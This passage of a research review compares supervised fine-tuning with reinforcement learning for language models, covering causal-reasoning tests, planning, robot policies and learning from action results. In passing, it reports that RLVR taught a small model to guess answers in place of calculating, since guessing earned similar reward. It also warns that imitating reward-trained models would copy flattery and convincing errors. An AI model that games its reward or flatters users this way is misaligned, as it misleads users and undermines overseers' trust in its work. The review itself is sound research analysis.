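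Supervised training often needed only part of the record. Repeated training on the last batch alone, 0.1% of the answers, brought the Qwen model within one point of the RL model on average. On the logic puzzles, the gap fell from 71.9 points to 0.9. A smaller model trained on primary-school maths needed the last 50 batches to get as close. A different model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well on two of four maths tests when trained on the recorded answers as when trained on new samples from the finished RL model.

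Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the work in reinforcement learning goes into finding better answers, and comparatively little into learning from them. Their evidence is strong for tasks whose answers can be checked. It also suggests a fairer version of the slogan: RL's objective is valuable because it produces good training data, which SFT can then learn from.

### Moving the data closer to the model

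Other researchers have tried to give SFT well-matched data without a full RL run. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, reduced the two methods to a common form. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and $p$ is the probability that the model is correct, then

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big|\,y\text{ correct}\big]$$

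Apart from the factor $p$, the right-hand side is the SFT update on the model's own correct answers. A method that samples new answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them is therefore a simple form of both SFT and RL.

Zhao and colleagues used this method to shorten reasoning, keeping only answers that were correct and under 3,500 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to maths problems shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186 on average, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%. The most accurate of the RL methods they compared scored 59.8% with 4,909 tokens. When they sampled new answers only once every 50 training steps, in a 7-billion-parameter model, the answers became only a little shorter and accuracy dropped substantially. The loss and the filter had not changed, so this is direct evidence that better-matched data helps. However, the experiment tested shortening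 answers in a familiar subject, not transfer to a new one. Chen and colleagues had found that less frequent sampling was enough to prevent most forgetting, so the need for fresh answers seems to depend on the task.

A model can't copy its own correct answers to problems it never solves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, deal with these by having the model rewrite a given solution in its own way. They combine two predictions for each token, $p_I$ from the model when it can see the solution and $p_m$ from the model when it can't:

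$$\log p = (1-\lambda)\log p_I + \lambda \log p_m$$

The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, rises with the uncertainty of $p_I$. At a decisive step in the calculation, the model given the solution is usually certain, so its prediction counts most. Where several wordings would do, it is less certain, so the rewritten answer mostly follows the model's ordinary style. Zhang and colleagues then discard rewritten answers that end in a wrong result.

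Before further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 33.5% on competition maths. SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 lowered that to 30.1%, while SFT on the model's own correct answers and the rewritten ones raised it to 36.6%, compared with 34.5% for DPO. General reasoning fell slightly with every method, from 61.8% to 60.3% after SFT on the rewritten answers and 59.8% after DPO. The comparison included only offline methods, so it does not show whether rewriting can replace PPO or GRPO.

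Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, begin with an expert's answer and change it gradually. Their target is the original model restricted to answers equivalent to the expert's, much like the target in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem about RL. At each step, the procedure proposes a new version $x'$ of the current answer $x$. If $x'$ is no longer equivalent, the procedure rejects it. Otherwise it accepts $x'$ with probability

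$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')\,\kappa(x \mid x')}{p(x)\,\kappa(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $p$ is the original model and $\kappa$ is the chance of proposing one version from the other. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, a version that the model finds more natural always replaces the old one, and a version half as likely replaces it half the time. Karan and colleagues prove that no step moves the distribution of answers further from the model on average, as measured by the KL divergence.

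Unlike RL or simple filtering, the procedure can teach solutions the model would almost never find by itself, because it starts with an expert's answer. Karan and colleagues report that SFT on the resulting answers often generalised better and caused less forgetting than strong on-policy methods, including RL. On chemistry problems, this training beat both SFT on the expert's original answers and a method in which the model learns from itself after seeing the expert's answer. If these results hold more widely, supervised training could get well-matched data from experts without first training another model by RL.

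### When no program can check the answer

None of these studies used a reward learned from human preferences. Nearly all relied on tasks with a definite answer, such as a sum, a route or a solved puzzle. Karan and colleagues also tried more open-ended tasks, but they still had to test whether a new answer was equivalent to the expert's. Zhang and colleagues state that their experiments do not show that their method can replace RLHF for teaching preferences or values.

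Most of the successful SFT recipes filter out wrong answers. For career advice or essays, a reward model would have to do the filtering, and the SFT model would learn the reward model's mistakes, much as an RLHF policy does. Sheng and colleagues' method needs no filter, so it could in principle copy an RLHF run on these tasks too, but it would copy flattery or convincing errors as faithfully as better answers.

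On a small scale, Kirk and colleagues trained their SFT model for the instruction task to imitate an RLHF-trained model, and it still scored below their RLHF model. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that training on many answers to each prompt, from a model closer to the one being trained, might have narrowed that gap. Nobody has yet run that comparison with human preferences.

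## Does reward training improve causal reasoning and action in environments?

Lampinen and colleagues' conjecture concerned causal strategies, but most of the comparisons so far used mathematics, puzzles or ordinary text. Reinforcement learning has outperformed SFT at predicting an action's effects when the prompt gives all the causal links and the model could already do some of the calculation. It has also outperformed imitation in simulated robots. There is much less evidence about discovering causal links by experiment, and none of these results used rewards learned from human feedback.

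### Three questions about one causal graph

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, tested the calculation. Each prompt described ten variables that could be 0 or 1, the links between them and all the probabilities, then asked one question. Part of one of their graphs is small enough to work through by hand. In it, A affects both B and C, and B also affects C. A is 0 with probability 0.51, and the other probabilities are:

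| Value of A | Chance that B is 0 | Chance that C is 0 when B is 0 | Chance that C is 0 when B is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

An intervention question asks how likely C is to be 0 if someone sets B to 0. Setting B does not change A, so the answer averages over A's usual values:

$$P(C=0 \mid do(B=0)) = 0.51 \times 0.94 + 0.49 \times 0.25 \approx 0.60$$

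An association question asks the same thing when we merely observe that B is 0. That observation is evidence about A, because B is rarely 0 unless A is 1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is 1 rises from 0.49 to 0.945, so

$$P(C=0 \mid B=0) = 0.055 \times 0.94 + 0.945 \times 0.25 \approx 0.29$$

A model that treats the intervention as an observation would therefore answer 0.29 instead of 0.60.

A counterfactual question might tell us that C is 0 and ask how likely C would have been to be 0 if someone had set B to 0. If B was already 0, nothing would have changed. If B was 1, C would have taken a new value, with the probabilities in the third column. The four combinations of A and B, each together with C being 0, have probabilities 0.010, 0.044, 0.245 and 0.182, which add up to about 0.480. B is 0 in the combinations with the two smallest probabilities, so the answer is

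$$\frac{0.010 + 0.044 + 0.245 \times 0.94 + 0.182 \times 0.25}{0.480} \approx 0.69$$

### Where reward beat supervised training

Lu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on 8,000 questions of each type and tested them on questions about new graphs. The RLVR models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Four-fifths of their reward depended on a correct answer and the rest on its format. The SFT models learned to give only the answer.

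A test answer counted as correct only if it came within 0.01 of the true probability. The main results leave out questions in which the observation or intervention made no measurable difference, because a model could answer those correctly by ignoring it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on test questions of the same type as the training questions.

| Model and training | Intervention | Association | Counterfactual |
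|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, SFT | 56.4 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| 3B, RLVR | 50.0 | 26.3 | 7.0 |
| 7B, SFT | 58.2 | 40.4 | 15.3 |
| 7B, RLVR | 90.4 | 57.4 | 13.6 |
| 32B, SFT | 69.8 | 48.0 | 18.1 |
| 32B, RLVR | 97.4 | 78.0 | 16.4 |

RLVR scored 17 to 32 points higher than SFT on interventions and associations in the two larger models, but lower in the smallest. SFT scored higher on counterfactuals at every size, although its lead in the larger models was only 12 questions out of 712, which could easily be chance.

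RLVR also led on counterfactuals when the excluded questions were restored, by about 15 points at 7B and 14 at 32B. These easier questions made up more than nine-tenths of the counterfactual set, so RLVR's lead on the full set probably comes mostly from better ordinary probability calculations rather than skill at counterfactuals.

In models of 7B parameters or more, RLVR also transferred better than SFT to question types the model had not trained on. A 7B model trained with RLVR only on association questions answered 87.5% of intervention questions correctly, compared with 60.7% after SFT. In the 3B model, neither method transferred consistently better.

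The transfer from associations to interventions doesn't contradict Pearl's argument that a learner can't answer questions about interventions from observations alone. His argument is about what the learner must know about the world, and these prompts supplied the whole causal model. As Lu and colleagues point out, this removes the difference in knowledge between the levels. It also makes associations harder than interventions, because the language model has to reason backwards from an observed effect to its possible causes.

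### How much of the lead came from reasoning

The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because only the RLVR models reasoned before answering. Reasoning alone had a large effect. Before any training on these questions, the 32B model answered 89.4% of intervention questions correctly when asked to reason, compared with 69.8% after SFT on answers. RLVR added only 8 points to the 89.4%. On association questions, where the untrained model had more room to improve, RLVR raised its score from 58.7% to 78.0%.

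Lu and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with a 7B model. They had the original model write 32 solutions to each training question, kept those with correct answers, and trained the model on them with SFT.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reasoning, before training | SFT on answers | SFT on reasoning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Intervention | 51.0 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 90.4 |
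| Association | Association | 18.6 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 57.4 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 7.3 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| Association | Intervention | 51.0 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 87.5 |
| Intervention | Association | 18.6 | 34.7 | 42.1 | 39.7 |
| Counterfactual | Association | 18.6 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 40.9 |

Adding reasoning to the SFT examples closed more than half of the gap with RLVR for models trained and tested on interventions, but none of it for associations. RLVR still led by 15 to 17 points in both cases. It did slightly worse than SFT with reasoning when models trained on interventions had to answer association questions.

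Lu and colleagues attribute RLVR's remaining lead to fresh samples generated during training. This is plausible because the original model solved few hard questions, so it gave SFT few correct examples. On the hardest interventions, the original model scored 16%, compared with 22% after SFT on its own reasoning and 59% after RLVR. As RLVR improves a model, more of its attempts at hard questions succeed, and training can reinforce them.

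But the amount of data also differed. RLVR generated about 1.9 million answers over the whole run, while the SFT examples came from 256,000 attempts, many of which were wrong and discarded. Hou and colleagues found that the number of answers explained much of reinforcement learning's advantage after training on maths. Lu and colleagues' experiment does not rule out the same explanation.

### What the models learned to do

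Lu and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify 80 solutions of each type before and after training. RLVR made the 7B model less likely to make errors such as treating an intervention as an observation. The share of solutions with an error in the derivation fell from 40% to 16% for interventions and from 68% to 50% for associations. These figures are approximate, since o4-mini agreed with a human check on 25 of 30 solutions.

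After RLVR, the 7B model also broke long calculations into steps more often. On the hardest intervention questions, it eliminated one or two variables at a time in 98% of its answers, up from 40% before. This is safer than finding a probability with a single formula that adds up every combination of the other variables. With seven other variables, that formula has 128 products, and a mistake in any one can make the answer wrong.

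RLVR taught the 3B model to guess instead of doing the full calculation. The share of its intervention solutions with no explicit summing over other variables rose from 36% before training to 80% after. Its attempts at a full calculation had rarely succeeded, so a quick guess probably earned at least as much reward. With the same reward, a model that could already do some of the calculation learned to do it carefully.

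The larger models reach the same limit on counterfactual questions. The standard method is to make a second copy of the graph for the imagined world and link it to the first through their shared randomness. Lu and colleagues found no model trying this in the solutions they read, and explaining the method in a prompt hint did not help. RLVR had no successful use of the method to reinforce, as in Qu's experiments with combined operations.

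The 7B model could answer simpler counterfactual questions. On 790 questions about graphs with three or four variables, where causes fully determined their effects, it scored 85% after RLVR and 61% after SFT. The difficulty therefore came from combining a counterfactual with causes that don't fully determine their effects.

### Finding the causes

Lu and colleagues generated their graphs with Lampinen and colleagues' procedure, but only Lampinen and colleagues' cloned agents had to discover causal links, including one that no training graph had contained. A model could score 97% on Lu and colleagues' intervention questions and still be unable to choose which experiment to run on an unfamiliar machine.

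*TRACE* (2026) comes closer to discovery by training a language model to investigate problems with hidden causes, using tables of data. The agent writes database queries, reads the results, decides what to look up next and then names a cause. A program has access to the true cause, so it can reward the answer. The model has 35 billion parameters, and the training set contains 4,472 problems.

Some runs in *TRACE* begin with SFT on 1,200 successful investigations by Claude Opus 4.8, and others begin with the base model. Comparing these runs tests whether demonstrations make reinforcement learning more effective, not whether reward works better than demonstrations. The agent also can't set a variable and see what follows, since it only chooses which existing records to read.

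The nearest direct comparison is still Chen and colleagues' bandit experiments, which found that SFT did as well in familiar games as training on the payouts did. However, bandit games have no causal links to discover.

### What exploration adds in theory

Planning a sequence of actions requires knowing what each action leads to, which is a simple kind of causal knowledge. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses planning as finding a route through a network. Each node is a situation, such as an arrangement of toy blocks, and each link is a possible move. A model trains on example routes between some pairs of nodes, then has to find routes between new pairs.

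They assume that the model's next move depends only on the target and the current node. The best fit to the SFT examples then gives each next node $k$ the probability

$$P(k \mid \text{target}, \text{current}) = \frac{N(\text{target}, \text{current}, k)}{\sum_{k'} N(\text{target}, \text{current}, k')}$$

where $N$ counts how often that combination occurs in the examples. Suppose the examples include one route from A through B to C and another from C to D, but none from A to D. A person could join the two. For the SFT model, every count with target D and current node A is zero, so the data give it no reason to prefer one move to another.

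Rewarding only valid routes, without a KL penalty, amounts to SFT on the model's own correct routes, as in Zhao and colleagues' method for shortening reasoning. In this account, reinforcement learning's advantage comes from exploration. If the model happens to try the route from A to D through B and C, that route joins the training data and fills in the missing counts.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a one-layer network and a random graph of 100 nodes. Further SFT on the same examples steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs of nodes, while reinforcement learning raised it. But the reward-trained model eventually produced only one route for each training pair, and its accuracy on new pairs then began to fall. A KL penalty kept the routes more varied but lowered training accuracy.

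Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move, did better on new pairs when the reward covered individual moves. The model gained a point for reaching the target and lost one for each impossible move. For a move to any node other than the target, Wang and colleagues prove that its score approaches:

- 1 if the move is possible and the target can be reached from there;
- 0 if only one of these is true;
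- −1 if neither is true.

These scores represent which moves lead where. Learning them requires trying every move in every situation often enough, and a reward that distinguishes impossible moves from possible ones. When Q-learning received a reward only for a complete valid route, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Ordinary RLHF also scores only the finished answer, but it uses policy gradients, which could learn from such a reward in these experiments.

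### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Robots provide a more direct test of the argument about compounding errors, because each movement changes what the robot sees next. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, which repeated an earlier study called RL4VLA, reports success in simulated scenes separately for each kind of change:

| What differed from training | SFT | PPO, 2 million steps | PPO started from SFT, 1 million steps |
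|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 92% | 87% |
| Appearance | 74% | 76% | 78% |
| Instructions | 60% | 75% | 69% |
| Movements | 46% | 82% | 51% |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT by 36 points when the robot had to move differently, but by only 2 when things just looked different. One would expect this if copying movements had led the robot into situations that no demonstration covered. The overall gap was 15 points, down from about 20 in the original study, because the repeat produced a better SFT policy. It used an eighth as many demonstrations and an eighth as much training, so the original SFT policy was a weak baseline.

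RLHF normally starts from an SFT model, but here PPO did worse with that start. After a million steps, PPO started from the SFT policy succeeded in 51% of the scenes that needed new movements, compared with 67% for PPO without that start. Penalising the robot early in training for departing from the SFT policy, then gradually removing the penalty, made better use of the demonstrations and reached 79% in the same number of steps. Each result comes from only one or two training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

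Practice alone may not be enough. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, had simulated robots practise picking up household objects, then compared three ways of learning from the attempts:

- **Filtered SFT** trained the robot to copy its own successful attempts.
- **Selection by a critic** left the robot's policy unchanged. A second network, the critic, learned to predict how well an action would turn out, and the robot took the best of 32 proposed actions.
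- **Training with a critic** changed the policy to favour actions that the critic rated highly.

When the training tasks were varied enough, the methods with a critic raised success by up to 58 points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects. Filtered SFT transferred much less. Training on 64 tasks with it lowered the robot's success with new objects by about 11 points.

All three methods used the robot's own attempts, so the difference came from what each method learned from those attempts. One likely reason is that filtered SFT copies everything in a successful attempt, including clumsy movements that the robot later corrected, while a critic can rate those movements lower. The main comparison did not include expert demonstrations, so it is stronger evidence for the value of a critic than for a general weakness of SFT.

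Training on more kinds of object also improved success with both new objects and new scenes, whereas adding scenes with a single object hardly helped with new objects. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues' cloned agents needed to train on many different causal structures. Changing the policy also carried a risk. With wine bottles, which were not among the training objects, the policy trained with a critic succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 44% for selection by a critic.

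### Learning from consequences without a reward

An agent can also learn from the results of its actions without anyone scoring them. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues began with expert demonstrations of tasks such as shopping online or planning a trip. At each step, they had the agent propose other actions, carried those out and recorded what happened. For example, an agent filling in a form might enter an invalid date and see an error message.

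They used these records in two ways. In the first, they trained the model to predict the result of each action before training it to copy the expert. In the second, the model compared the results of its own action and the expert's, explained why the expert's was better, and then learned to produce both the explanation and the expert's action. Both methods use the ordinary SFT loss.

Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments with all three models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the household task, the agent must find and move objects in a simulated home. The unfamiliar version of the task is outside the training distribution.

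| Task | Imitation | Predicting results | Explaining differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Trip planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Household tasks, familiar | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Household tasks, unfamiliar | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |

Predicting results cut the drop in success on unfamiliar household tasks from 17 points to 8. The gains were smaller in some other tests, such as unfamiliar problems involving software tools, where the same model improved from 6.7% to 8.0% at best.

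The agent's records contain real interventions, because the agent chose each action and saw what followed. A control experiment suggests that seeing the results mattered. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing the results of the alternatives, its success rate at online shopping fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. These explanations could include invented facts about the environment, which training taught the model to repeat.

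This is good evidence for the part of the 2023 conjecture that concerns acting, and it separates the effect of acting from the effect of reward. Training with reward afterwards was still useful. On the three tasks where Zhang and colleagues added reinforcement learning, models that had first learned from consequences ended with higher scores than models that had first only copied the expert. Models trained by reinforcement learning without a supervised stage scored lowest.

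### Preference training and experiments

No study has turned up that trains a language model on human preferences and then tests how well it finds causes by experiment, though a wider search might find one. The closest is *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), which uses DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose interventions. The model proposes four interventions, such as setting one variable to 1.3. A program calculates a reward for each, and the intervention with the highest reward becomes the preferred answer and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer.

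*ACE* uses the loss from preference training but no human preferences. The prompt lists the direct causes of every variable, so the model does not have to discover them. It chooses experiments that help measure how those causes affect each variable.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with DPO, treating the expert's action as preferred and the agent's own alternatives as rejected. Success at online shopping rose from 47.3% to 53.1%, about half the gain from learning to predict results. Training collapsed within tens of steps, so the 53.1% comes from the best model saved before the collapse. The pairs identified the expert's action but contained no information about what the other actions would have done.
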